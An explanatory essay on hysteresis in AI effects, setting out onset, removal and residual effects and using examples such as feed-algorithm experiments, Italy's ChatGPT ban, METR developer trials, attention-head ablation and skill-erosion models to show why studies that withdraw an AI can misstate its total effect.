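# Hysteresis in AI effects, and why studies that remove the AI can miss them

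## What does it mean for an effect to outlast the AI that caused it?

A social media feed's algorithm shows a user posts from strangers, and the user follows some of those accounts. If the user later switches the algorithm off, they still follow those accounts, and the posts keep appearing in their feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern from an experiment on X. Such an effect shows hysteresis, meaning that the present state depends on past exposure, so removing the cause does not restore the earlier state.

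The same thing can happen wherever people use an AI system for a while and then stop. A chatbot may change someone's mind about a political question, and a doctor who has relied on diagnostic software may read scans differently without it. It can also happen inside AI models, since developers train them in stages and often count on a later stage to correct an earlier one. Researchers commonly study a technology's effects through a withdrawal study, which takes the technology away from people or systems already exposed to it and measures the change. That change does not include effects that persist after the withdrawal.

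Lasting effects can be good or bad. Teaching, for example, is meant to have effects that outlast the lesson. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) cites writing practice with AI support that improved people's later unaided writing, but also medical trainees who kept repeating an AI system's systematic error after its advice had stopped.

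### From iron to unemployment

The word "hysteresis" comes from a Greek term for lagging behind or falling short. In *On effects of retentiveness in the magnetisation of iron and steel* (1882), the physicist James Alfred Ewing described gradually loading and then unloading a stretched iron wire. The wire's thermoelectric quality (roughly, how it turns a difference in temperature into a voltage) lagged behind the changing stress. On a graph, the loading and unloading curves had a wide area between them, so the wire could be in two different conditions at the same load, depending on what had happened to it before.

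Ewing proposed looking for the same behaviour in magnetisation, which is now the textbook case. A magnetic field lines up small regions inside a piece of iron. When the field goes away, part of the alignment stays, and undoing it takes heat or a field in the opposite direction.

Economists later borrowed the word for slumps that leave unemployment high after their causes have passed. In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) noted that British unemployment had peaked at 3.3 percent between 1945 and 1970 but was above 12 percent when they wrote. They suggested that a shock can move the "natural" rate to which, in most theories, unemployment eventually returns. Their favoured mechanism is wage bargaining. People with jobs bargain for a wage that keeps their own jobs safe, and people without jobs have no say. After a recession, fewer people have jobs,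 and they bargain for a wage that suits themselves without regard to rehiring those who lost theirs, so employment stays low.

### Four histories and four effects

Effects that outlast an AI system are easier to define if we divide time into two periods and label each by whether the system was absent (N) or present (A). This gives four possible exposure histories.

| Exposure history | First period | Second period | A user of the feed who… |
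|---|---|---|---|
| NN | absent | absent | never has the algorithm |
| NA | absent | present | switches it on between the periods |
| AN | present | absent | switches it off between the periods |
| AA | present | present | has it throughout |

Now take one outcome, such as the number of political accounts a user follows, and measure it at the end of the second period under every history. The total effect is the difference between having had the algorithm all along and never having had it. The onset effect is the difference between having newly gained it and never having had it. The removal effect sets those who kept the algorithm against those who lost it. The residual effect sets those who lost it against those who never had it, and so measures what remains. In symbols, with $Y_{AN}$ for the outcome under history AN and so on:

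- Total effect: $Y_{AA} - Y_{NN}$
- Onset effect: $Y_{NA} - Y_{NN}$
- Removal effect: $Y_{AA} - Y_{AN}$
- Residual effect: $Y_{AN} - Y_{NN}$

Each of these is a difference between two histories at the same moment, not between before and after. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues define residual effect similarly, as the state a person reaches after one course of interaction minus the state the same person would have reached after another. They add that the comparison can be with a different way of using AI, such as thinking first and asking the chatbot afterwards, rather than with a life without it.

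Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so they compare groups. In a randomised experiment, chance decides which participants get which treatment, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck. The control group goes without the treatment, and researchers use its results to estimate what would have happened to the others without it. When the outcome is a share of people, they usually report the difference in percentage points, which means one percentage minus another. For example, American unemployment rose from 4.8 to 8.3 percent in the recession of 1973–1975, a rise of 3.5 percentage points, or nearly three quarters of the original rate.

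### What carries the past forward

An effect can outlast its cause only if something, called the stored state, preserves it after the cause is withdrawn. For the feed, the stored state is the list of followed accounts; for a persuaded voter, it is a belief; and for the iron, it is the alignment of its parts. Some stored states are much easier to undo than others. Unfollowing an account takes a second, but the user may not think to do it.

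*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how an AI system's scores can enter an organisation's records as though they were facts and keep shaping decisions after the system is gone. The evidence for its two cases differs greatly in strength. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down women's applications, but no public account shows whether the tool changed how recruiters judged people afterwards, and Frimpong presents any such influence as inference. The second case, a fraud-detection algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019, is better documented. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, often forcing them to repay tens of thousands of euros, and in 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Withdrawing the software does not cancel such debts. It is harder to say how much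 of the harm the algorithm caused, because we cannot observe what the same officials would have done without it.

In an AI model, the stored state is the model's weights. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines these as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to fit a set of examples. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning starts from the weights left by earlier training, so that earlier training can affect the result.

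A short calculation shows how even the order of training can leave a trace. Suppose a model takes one small step on data source P and then one on source Q. The step on P moves the weights by $-\eta g_P$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_P$ is the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on P rises fastest. Training on Q now starts from a slightly different point, and Q's gradient there is roughly $g_Q - \eta H_Q g_P$, where $H_Q$ describes how Q's gradient changes as the weights move. In the opposite order, the correction is $H_P g_Q$ instead. The two resulting models therefore differ by about

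$$\eta^2 (H_Q g_P - H_P g_Q),$$

although both have seen exactly the same data. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, used this quantity to work out which of two trained models had followed which order, and got it right in 92 percent of cases across four language models, where guessing would give 50. The trace grew fainter with further training.

Models' weights can also differ in ways that don't show in their behaviour. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that were trained on different material at the end of pretraining. After fine-tuning, they matched on following instructions, refusing requests and general capability, but after a further, identical round of training they differed. Equal behaviour therefore doesn't prove that models with different histories have the same stored state, and testing only current behaviour can miss the difference.

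### Slow fading, missing tools and changes that were coming anyway

An effect that is still present the day after the AI is withdrawn may already be fading. Whether a fading effect counts as hysteresis depends on how strictly the term is defined. In the strict sense that Blanchard and Summers give, unemployment shows hysteresis when its current level depends on its past levels with coefficients that sum to 1, so that a shock never shrinks. They use a looser sense, in which the sum only has to be close to 1. The difference becomes large over a few decades. Their simplest estimate for Britain, from about a century of data, is a coefficient of 0.93, which means that 93 percent of any deviation carries over from one year to the next. At that rate, half of a shock is gone in under ten years and less than 3 percent remains after fifty, whereas with a coefficient of 1 all of it would remain. The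 estimate has a standard error of 0.04, so even a century of data does not clearly rule out 1.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, draws the line by mechanism instead, separating structural hysteresis from "merely slow adjustment". The paper is a theoretical model, without data, of people who let AI do their searching and diagnosing for them. Their capacity to handle unfamiliar problems, $z$, runs from 0 to 1. Exploring on one's own builds it and routine work wears it down. The crucial assumption is that a weak capacity is disproportionately hard to rebuild, because rebuilding needs mentors, habits and some competence to start from. With Battu's illustrative numbers and the AI switched off, capacity changes at the rate

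$$3.4\,z^2(1-z) - 0.15\,z.$$

This is zero at about 0.05 and again at about 0.95. A person whose capacity has sunk to 0.10 climbs back towards 0.95, slowly at first. A person at 0.04 keeps sinking, even though the AI is gone and the surroundings are the same as before it came. These two people would look much alike on the day of withdrawal, and we could tell them apart only by waiting or by deliberately retraining them. The trap is narrow on these numbers, since recovery fails only after nearly all of the capacity has gone. A different assumption about rebuilding would remove the trap and make recovery smooth.

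Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues insist that poorer performance after the loss of a useful resource is not in itself evidence that using the resource harmed anyone. An accountant who loses a spreadsheet, for example, works more slowly that same afternoon but is no worse at accounting. Among the four histories, people with history AA still have the tool at the end and people with history AN do not, so the removal effect includes the loss of the tool itself. People with histories AN and NN both work without it. If those two groups perform equally well, the tool was useful but left its users unchanged on that measure.

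Some permanent changes would have happened anyway. People practise, tire, forget and get feedback whether or not they use AI. A student's unaided essays may well improve over a year with a chatbot, and the improvement may last, but the student might also have improved without it. Only a comparison with the NN history can show how much of the change the chatbot caused. Where no control group exists, as when studying unemployment across a whole continent, researchers have to rule out other explanations one at a time. Blanchard and Summers checked, among other things, whether unemployment benefits had grown relative to earnings and whether the unemployed increasingly had the wrong skills for the vacancies, and found no clear trend in either for Britain.

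This last confusion can also occur in controlled laboratory experiments. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports what it calls hysteresis in a form of fine-tuning that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, with a setting called β that affects the strength of the training. Some copies of a model trained for 200 steps at a β of 0.01. Others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01, so both groups finished on the same setting. On a small set of logic problems, where a positive score means that the model favours the right answer, the direct route averaged +0.29 and the detour −0.12. The direct route scored higher in all five repetitions, which is suggestive for so small a study. But the copies that took the detour had also trained for twice as long. Pollanen treats this as making their low scores more striking, though longer fine-tuning might itself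 have made them worse at logic. In the terms used above, the experiment compares AN with a single N. It lacks an NN, which would be a run of 400 steps at 0.01.

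## Why can removing the AI give the wrong answer about its effect?

In a withdrawal study, the people who keep the AI system and the people who lose it have all used it already, so any lasting change it has made in them is present on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. To see how much goes missing, take the total effect, $Y_{AA} - Y_{NN}$, then subtract the outcome after withdrawal, $Y_{AN}$, and add it back:

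$$Y_{AA} - Y_{NN} = (Y_{AA} - Y_{AN}) + (Y_{AN} - Y_{NN})$$

The first bracket is the removal effect and the second is the residual effect, so the total effect is their sum. This is true of any outcome and needs no assumption about how people or machines behave. A withdrawal study measures only the removal effect, so its result equals the total effect only if the residual effect is zero.

Two invented examples show what happens otherwise. In one, a feed algorithm shifts its users' opinions on a 100-point scale. In the other, pupils use an AI tutor and then take a test with or without its help.

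| | Opinion score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI (NN) | 50 | 70 |
| Had it throughout (AA) | 56 | 90 |
| Had it, then lost it (AN) | 55 | 60 |
| **Total effect** (AA − NN) | 6 | 20 |
| **Removal effect** (AA − AN) | 1 | 30 |
| **Residual effect** (AN − NN) | 5 | −10 |

The feed algorithm has moved its users' opinions by 6 points, and 5 of those points remain after it is removed. A researcher who takes it away from some users therefore finds a difference of only 1 point and may conclude that the algorithm hardly matters. With the tutor, the error goes the other way. Pupils who lose it score 30 points below those who keep it, but pupils who keep it score only 20 points above those who never had it. The other 10 points are ability that the tutor's users have lost, which the withdrawal study counts as part of the tutor's benefit.

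In general, the removal effect is the total effect minus the residual effect. Removal therefore understates the total effect when the residual effect has the same sign, and overstates it when the signs are opposite. If the residual effect has the same sign and is larger than the total, the removal effect has the wrong sign. For instance, if the people who lost the feed algorithm had averaged 58, the study would have suggested that the algorithm lowers the score by 2 points.

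### Two readings of a null result

Suppose now that people who keep the algorithm and people who lose it both average 56. If people who never had it would also average 56, the algorithm never had any effect. If they would average 50, the algorithm moved opinion by 6 points, and the whole shift remained after it was removed. The withdrawal study produces the same data in both cases. Recruiting more participants doesn't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the difference between AA and AN, which is zero either way. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about people who never had the algorithm.

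Earlier experiments switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram and found no change in political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this result does not mean the algorithms have no political impact.

Researchers also report a null result when an effect is too small for their sample to detect. Persistence makes this more likely because it shrinks the effect of removing the AI. The sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If 200 people were enough to detect the 6-point total effect of the invented feed, detecting the 1-point removal effect would take about 7,200.

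### Outages and bans

Several studies of AI at work use moments when people suddenly lost access to it. Comparing people who chose to adopt a tool with those who didn't can mislead, because adopters may be more skilled or more motivated. A ban or a breakdown affects everyone at once, regardless of skill or motivation.

Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used data on 88,022 software developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to compare changes in activity in Italy with those in France and Portugal. During the ban, Italian developers' output of code and new projects fell by 6.4 percent relative to the other countries, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 percent. The paper describes the first result as a 6.4 percent increase in productivity from access to ChatGPT.

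But the study measured the effect of losing access. Insofar as these developers used ChatGPT, the French and Portuguese had it in both periods (AA), the Italians had it only in the first (AN), and no group went without it in both (NN). The drop in output from losing ChatGPT would equal the gain from having it if earlier use had no lasting effect. That is somewhat plausible, since ChatGPT was only about four months old, but it fits poorly with the study's conclusion that ChatGPT helps developers acquire skills. If ChatGPT had already helped some Italians learn a programming language, they still knew that language during the ban, so the drop in their output understates how much ChatGPT had raised it.

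The result also depends on how soon after the withdrawal it is measured, so an effect measured after four days is not equivalent to one measured after four weeks. Bonabi and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of the four days before the ban with the four days after it, which found no significant overall change in output but an improvement among less experienced developers. They think such a short window misses much of the effect, because software work runs in cycles of design, coding and testing. People may also need time to find a substitute or return to their old methods.

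WashU (2023) reports that other researchers used the same ban to judge generative AI's overall value by tracking the relative stock-market valuations of Italian firms. This method could instead overstate AI's value. Losing a tool disrupts a firm that has planned its work around it, but not a firm that never adopted it. If investors priced in that disruption, the firm's value would fall by more than the tool had added.

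Unlike the studies of the ban, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) had records from before the workers got the tool. It covered 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The firm introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. Overall, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent.

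The assistant occasionally broke down for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. When it was working, it made chats roughly 10 to 15 percent shorter than before its introduction, and during outages they were still 15 to 25 percent shorter. This suggests that the agents had learned from it. Someone who compared outages only with the times when the assistant was working would miss this, and conclude that it did nothing for speed or even slowed people down. During outages, agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than before they had it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The gain appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

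The sizes of the effects are less certain than the pattern. Outages were rare, which makes the estimates noisy. They also did not occur at random, so the chats during them may have been easier. But this is evidence from a real workplace that some benefit remained when the AI was unavailable, and a withdrawal study alone would have missed it.

Without a record of how people worked before they had a tool, it is hard to interpret what happens when they lose it. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable! (2026)*, knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models, and the researchers identified gaps in their work practices. Some of those gaps may have existed before the workers used chatbots, and others may have resulted from that use. Diaries from people who had never adopted language models would help distinguish the two.

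### Developers who don't want to work without AI

A randomised trial can have the same problem, because its no-AI group may consist of habitual AI users. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a well-known trial of this kind. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks from their own projects, 246 in all, and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

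Nearly all the developers had used language models before, typically for tens to hundreds of hours. Their unaided tasks therefore show how fast experienced users work when they can't use AI (AN), not how fast they would have been had they never used it (NN). Each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so any lasting change in their skill affected both, and comparing the two couldn't detect it.

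Suppose a developer needed 60 minutes for a typical task before ever using AI. After a year of using it, the same task takes 60 minutes with AI and 75 without. A trial that removed the AI at that point would find that AI cuts the time by 20 percent, yet the developer is no faster than at the start. If the developer would still have needed 60 minutes had they never used AI, the whole measured benefit comes from their becoming slower without it.

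Becker and colleagues recorded only one developer as having more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, an AI code editor, and that developer worked faster with AI. They caution that using AI may weaken unaided skills, so a speedup like this could come mostly from slower work without AI. The trial offers no evidence that this happened. A second developer later told them that he also had long experience with Cursor, and including his tasks reduces the experienced group's speedup from about 25 percent to roughly zero. Lost skill also can't explain the early-2025 result, which was a slowdown with AI, because slower unaided work would make AI look better.

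The problem got worse as developers became used to stronger tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*) consider its data unreliable. The main reason is that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably put off others.

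Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who did take part told METR (2026) that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. For ten developers from the original trial, tasks now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 percent less time with AI, and that confidence interval also included zero.

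METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because the missing people and tasks are the ones AI helps most. That seems right for the removal effect, the difference AI makes to these developers now, but the total effect isn't necessarily larger too. If the developers' unaided skill had declined, they could work much better with AI than without it, yet only slightly better than if they had never used it. METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers expecting more from AI, and its account gives no evidence that they have become worse programmers. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and a person could feel that way without having become a slower walker.

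For the same reason, the change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster among returning developers doesn't measure how much the tools improved. Better tools would produce that change, but so would developers having more practice with them or working more slowly without them. The selection of tasks also differs between the trials.

METR's options for a new design include shorter experiments with higher pay, tasks chosen by the researchers, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects that more of them would refuse to take part. All three could improve estimates of AI's effect on its current users, but a no-AI group drawn from those users still would not show how people work if they have never had AI.

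Surveys avoid the refusals because nobody has to give up AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that such estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest ones of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged their own speed in the first trial. Respondents also have to imagine how they would work if they had never started using AI, which may be hard for people who have used it for years.

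### Deleting parts of a neural network

Researchers who study the insides of AI models also remove parts of them to learn what those parts do. In an ablation, they switch off one component of a trained network, or replace its output with something uninformative, and see how the model's answers change. Other components may compensate, so the answers may change little even when the removed component normally does a lot.

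*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, units that carry information between words, help it choose that name. The model's score for the correct name exceeds its score for the other by 2.57. Deleting all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, or about 11 percent, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Deleting the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

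The backups are also hard to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup that is completely inactive in the intact model can look exactly like a component that does nothing on any measurement of single components. They therefore delete the main heads first, then check which other components have become more important. This method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method they tried that examines only the intact model.

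Compensation has been found in several models, not just one small one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters and compared how strongly each layer's own output favours the predicted word with how far that word's score falls after ablation. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's own output had contributed, even though ablation may also disrupt later layers. The compensation is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models (2024)* found it in many later attention heads of another model, but deleting those heads still left a small, noticeable difference. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision (2026)* found compensation in an image model, and used random disturbances of equal size to show that it depends on what the deleted block had computed.

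Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the backups were active all along, rather than switching on when the main component fails. On their account, some components act as counterweights, constantly counteracting the main one. Suppose the main component adds 5 points to the score of the right answer and a counterweight, reacting to it, takes off 2. Deleting the main component removes both contributions, so the score falls by 3 points, not 5.

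Deletion alone can't show whether a component switches on or acts as a counterweight, so Ahmad and colleagues weakened the main signal by degrees. A component that switches on should do nothing until the signal has weakened past some threshold, while a counterweight should respond in proportion. In four models that had to judge statements true or false, 68 of 81 candidate components responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well. These results show that a component can appear to start compensating without having changed. They don't show that all compensation works this way, because the researchers had picked the candidates for their links to words about truth and falsity.

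On either account, compensation hides an effect but is not hysteresis. The ablations in these experiments don't change the weights of the remaining components, which respond to different inputs within the same calculation. When the researcher restores the deleted part, the model gives its original answers again, because it has stored nothing from the ablation. The researcher can also reveal the hidden effect by deleting the backups too, but switching off more features of a feed won't show what its users would have thought if they had never seen it.

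### When removal is the right design

A small drop after ablation is still useful to an engineer who wants to shrink a model by deleting parts of it, because the engineer needs to know how well the remaining parts perform, including any compensation. Similarly, a withdrawal study is the right design for finding out what switching the AI off now would achieve. A regulator who ordered the invented feed to drop its algorithm would move its current users' opinions by 1 point rather than 6.

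Removing the AI is a good way to find out how much people currently rely on it. A study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) found that stock trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially in firms with fresh news. The drop is direct evidence that investors rely on ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how much they would trade if ChatGPT had never existed.

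The invented school could use a withdrawal study to predict that cancelling its AI tutor just before the test would lower its current pupils' scores by 30 points. That figure doesn't apply to next year's pupils, who have never used the tutor. Their scores would rise by 20 points for as long as they kept it, but if they then had to take the test without it, they would score 10 points lower than if they had never used it.

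## When does an effect fade, and when does it stay?

How much a withdrawal study misses depends on what happens to the change the AI caused after the AI is removed. The change may fade at a steady rate, stay until somebody undoes it, or reverse only if it has not gone past a certain point. A study that ends soon after the AI is removed can get similar results in all three cases.

### Fading by halves

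Suppose a feed algorithm has shifted its users' opinions, and that without the algorithm the shift halves every 10 weeks. If $h$ is this half-life, the share of the shift that has disappeared $t$ weeks after withdrawal is

$$1 - 2^{-t/h}.$$

After two weeks this is $1 - 2^{-0.2}$, or about 13 percent. A researcher who compares long-term users with people who lost the algorithm two weeks ago finds only 13 percent of the accumulated change. The other 87 percent is still present in both groups. The researcher would find 24 percent after four weeks, the length of Italy's ChatGPT ban, and 90 percent after 33 weeks.

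Slow fading also lets small effects build up. Say that each week with the algorithm moves opinion by 1 point, and that 93.3 percent of the existing shift survives from one week to the next, which is the same 10-week half-life. The shift is then 1 point after one week, 7.5 points after ten weeks and 14.5 after a year. It levels off where the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, at

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.933} \approx 15 \text{ points}.$$

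A weekly push of 1 point would level off at 2 points if the effect had a half-life of one week, and at about 75 points if the half-life were a year. A one-week experiment would find 1 point in both cases.

In this example, long-term users who have gone two weeks without the algorithm are 1.93 points below those who kept it, and new users who have had it for two weeks are 1.93 points above people who never had it. When changes simply add up and fade, the removal effect equals the onset effect over the same period, because both measure what the latest two weeks of exposure contributed. A match between them therefore doesn't show that the total effect is small; here it is about 15 points. A clear difference suggests that something other than simple fading is happening.

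Ten weeks is a plausible half-life for an unused skill. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted a decay curve to a meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 studies of people who stopped practising something. The fitted half-lives were about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. At those rates, people lose 18 percent of a cognitive skill and 9 percent of a physical one after two weeks without practice. The rates apply directly to a skill that a pupil learned from an AI tutor and then stopped using. They don't measure relearning, so they can't show how quickly people regain a skill that they lost by relying on AI.

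A constant half-life is also an assumption. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own forgetting, and one of the curves he fitted was a power function, which drops steeply and then flattens. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated his experiment with one participant, who spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them up to 31 days later. Their results resembled his, and the curve probably jumps upwards at 24 hours. Suppose the share of an effect that remains after $t$ weeks is $1/\sqrt{1+t}$. After two weeks, 58 percent remains. From that figure, a researcher who assumed a constant half-life would calculate a half-life of two and a half weeks and predict that less than a millionth of the effect would remain after a year. Under the power function, 14 percent would remain. A short study can thus make an effect look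 more temporary than it is.

### Changes that wait to be undone

Some stored states don't fade. A follow lasts until the user cancels it, so if nobody cancels any, switching off the algorithm won't reveal the follows it produced, however long the researcher waits. In practice, people do unfollow accounts, but a user who drops 1 percent of them each month would take nearly six years to lose half, which is too slow for any ordinary experiment to distinguish from permanence. An AI model's weights don't change at all until someone trains the model again. Further training may wear away the traces of earlier training, as it did with the traces of training order that Sweeney measured.

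A lasting state can also sustain one that would otherwise fade. Suppose that 0.8 points of the weekly 1-point push in the earlier example come from accounts that users followed because of the algorithm, and 0.2 from posts that the algorithm adds itself. After the algorithm is switched off, the followed accounts still push opinions by 0.8 points a week. The shift therefore falls from 15 points to 12 and stays there, although opinions still fade at the same rate as before. A researcher who extrapolated from the first few weeks of decline would wrongly expect the whole shift to disappear.

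Habits can also make a change last, including a change caused by taking the technology away. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports an experiment that paid people to spend less time on social media, and they continued to use it less after the payments ended. The study included roughly 2,000 American adults and the payments lasted three weeks, according to the Hamilton Project, the economic policy group that published the work. Researchers who take a technology away and later give it back should not assume that people will return to using it as they did before.

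### A threshold between recovery and collapse

Battu's model of adaptive capacity, in which one person recovers after the withdrawal while another keeps declining, consists of two equations. AI use, $a$, runs from 0 to 1 and reduces the amount of exploring that people do for themselves, $s$:

$$s = s_0 - \alpha a.$$

Adaptive capacity, $z$, then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\, s\, z^{\gamma}(1-z) - \rho\,(1-s)\,z.$$

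The first term represents rebuilding and the second represents wear. Battu illustrates the model with $\eta = 4$, $\rho = 1$, $\gamma = 2$, $s_0 = 0.85$ and $\alpha = 0.60$, so exploration is 0.85 without AI and 0.25 with full AI use.

Capacity stays constant when rebuilding and wear balance. One such steady state is zero, where there is nothing left to build on. To find the others, we divide by $z$ and rearrange:

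$$z(1-z) = \frac{1-s}{4s}.$$

The left side peaks at 0.25 when capacity is 0.5. As long as the right side is below 0.25, two levels of capacity satisfy the equation. The upper level is stable, so a person who falls slightly below it recovers. The lower level is a threshold below which capacity falls to zero and above which it rises toward the upper level. Zero is also stable.

More AI use means less exploration, which raises the right side and brings the two levels closer together. They meet when exploration has fallen to 0.50. The critical level of AI use is therefore

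$$a_c = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{0.60} \approx 0.58.$$

If someone starts with high capacity and keeps AI use at 0.50, their capacity falls from 0.95 to 0.71 and stays there, then recovers fully if the AI is withdrawn. When AI use is above 0.58, the upper level no longer exists, and capacity falls towards zero for as long as use stays that high.

When AI use returns to zero, exploration returns to 0.85 and the two capacity levels reappear, at about 0.046 and 0.954. Battu's hysteresis proposition is that anyone who has fallen below the lower level by then keeps losing capacity, even though a high level is again sustainable. With these numbers, a person would have to lose 95 percent of their original capacity to fall that far.

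The model has no real time scale, but we can give it one by assuming that, without any exploration, capacity would halve every 48 days, as cognitive skills do in Krakauer's fit. The table shows what happens under this assumption to people who start at 0.954, use AI fully for a while and then lose access to it.

| Weeks of full AI use | Capacity at withdrawal | Weeks to climb back to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
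| 12 | 0.50 | 12 |
| 39 | 0.10 | 56 |
| 49 | 0.05 | 195 |
| 53 | 0.04 | never |

One person takes almost four years to recover, while another, who used the AI for four weeks longer, never does. Even after waiting ten weeks, a researcher could hardly tell them apart, because in that time the first gains less than 0.001 and the second loses less than 0.001.

Even someone who would never recover alone could recover with help. Battu suggests retraining, or a temporary change in conditions that moves the threshold below the person's current capacity. For example, if protected practice raised exploration from 0.85 to 0.95, the threshold would drop to 0.013. Someone at 0.04 would begin to improve, and after about three months they would pass the original threshold of 0.046 and could keep improving without the extra practice.

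Battu's numbers are only illustrative, so 0.58 and 0.046 are not predictions about real workers. The trap also depends on increasing returns to rebuilding ($\gamma > 1$). If we change only $\gamma$, setting it to 1, the person at 0.04 returns to 0.90 in 18 weeks.

Research on memory gives some reason to doubt this assumption for individuals. People usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it, an advantage psychologists call savings. *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation* gives the example of a skier who performs close to her old level after eight months away. It also studies an exception, the unconscious correction of movement errors, in which people adapt less the second time. However, Battu's reasons for increasing returns include mentors and institutional memory, which a firm can lose altogether when experienced staff leave.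 The assumption therefore seems more plausible for organisations, and for beginners who never acquired the skill, than for experts who are out of practice. Direct evidence is lacking, and Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, call irreversible cognitive decline from AI a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

Some models that appear to rule out recovery only make it slow. In Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, a person with no capability left can still relearn, but the paper describes this as so slow that removing the AI brings no meaningful recovery. With delegation to AI set to zero, their equation for capability $H$ becomes

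$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha_H (H + 0.01)(1 - H),$$

where $\alpha_H$ is the learning rate. This is always positive below full capability, and it speeds up as capability returns. Climbing from nothing to 0.9 takes only about three times as long as climbing from 0.5 to 0.9, whatever the learning rate. Recovery may take very long if learning is slow, but in that case it is slow for people who have lost only half their capability too.

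### Traps that close when the AI comes back

People's choices can also create a trap, even if every individual is able to recover. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), skill has a single stable level for any fixed amount of delegation, and without AI it returns to its maximum. Two outcomes become possible only because people delegate more when the AI outperforms them. They then practice less, which makes the AI look better still. If researchers took the AI away for long enough, they would see a full recovery, but if they gave it back while people were still worse than the AI, the decline could start again. A more capable AI increases the range of starting points that lead to low skill.

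Reducing access to an AI tool may not restore a user's skill, even when removing the tool entirely would. In Krakauer's model, where reliance also depends on skill, a well-trained user's competence collapses once the tool's availability rises above 0.87 of its maximum, and returns only when availability falls below about 0.38. Cutting availability from 0.9 to 0.6 would therefore not restore competence. Krakauer acknowledges that the evidence for two stable states is so far only correlational.

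*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models the trap in a whole population. Each person's skill recovers smoothly with practice, but people tend to copy colleagues who are doing better. Someone who gives up AI after long use performs badly at first, so few others follow, and they may go back to AI before their skill has returned. In one set of simulations, unaided expert work was worth 1 and AI-assisted work was worth 0.6, except during a temporary boost that raised it to 1.2. After a boost of 15 time units, the population went back to working mostly without AI in all 20 runs. After 17 units, it stayed with AI every time, even though AI-assisted work was again worth only 0.6. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

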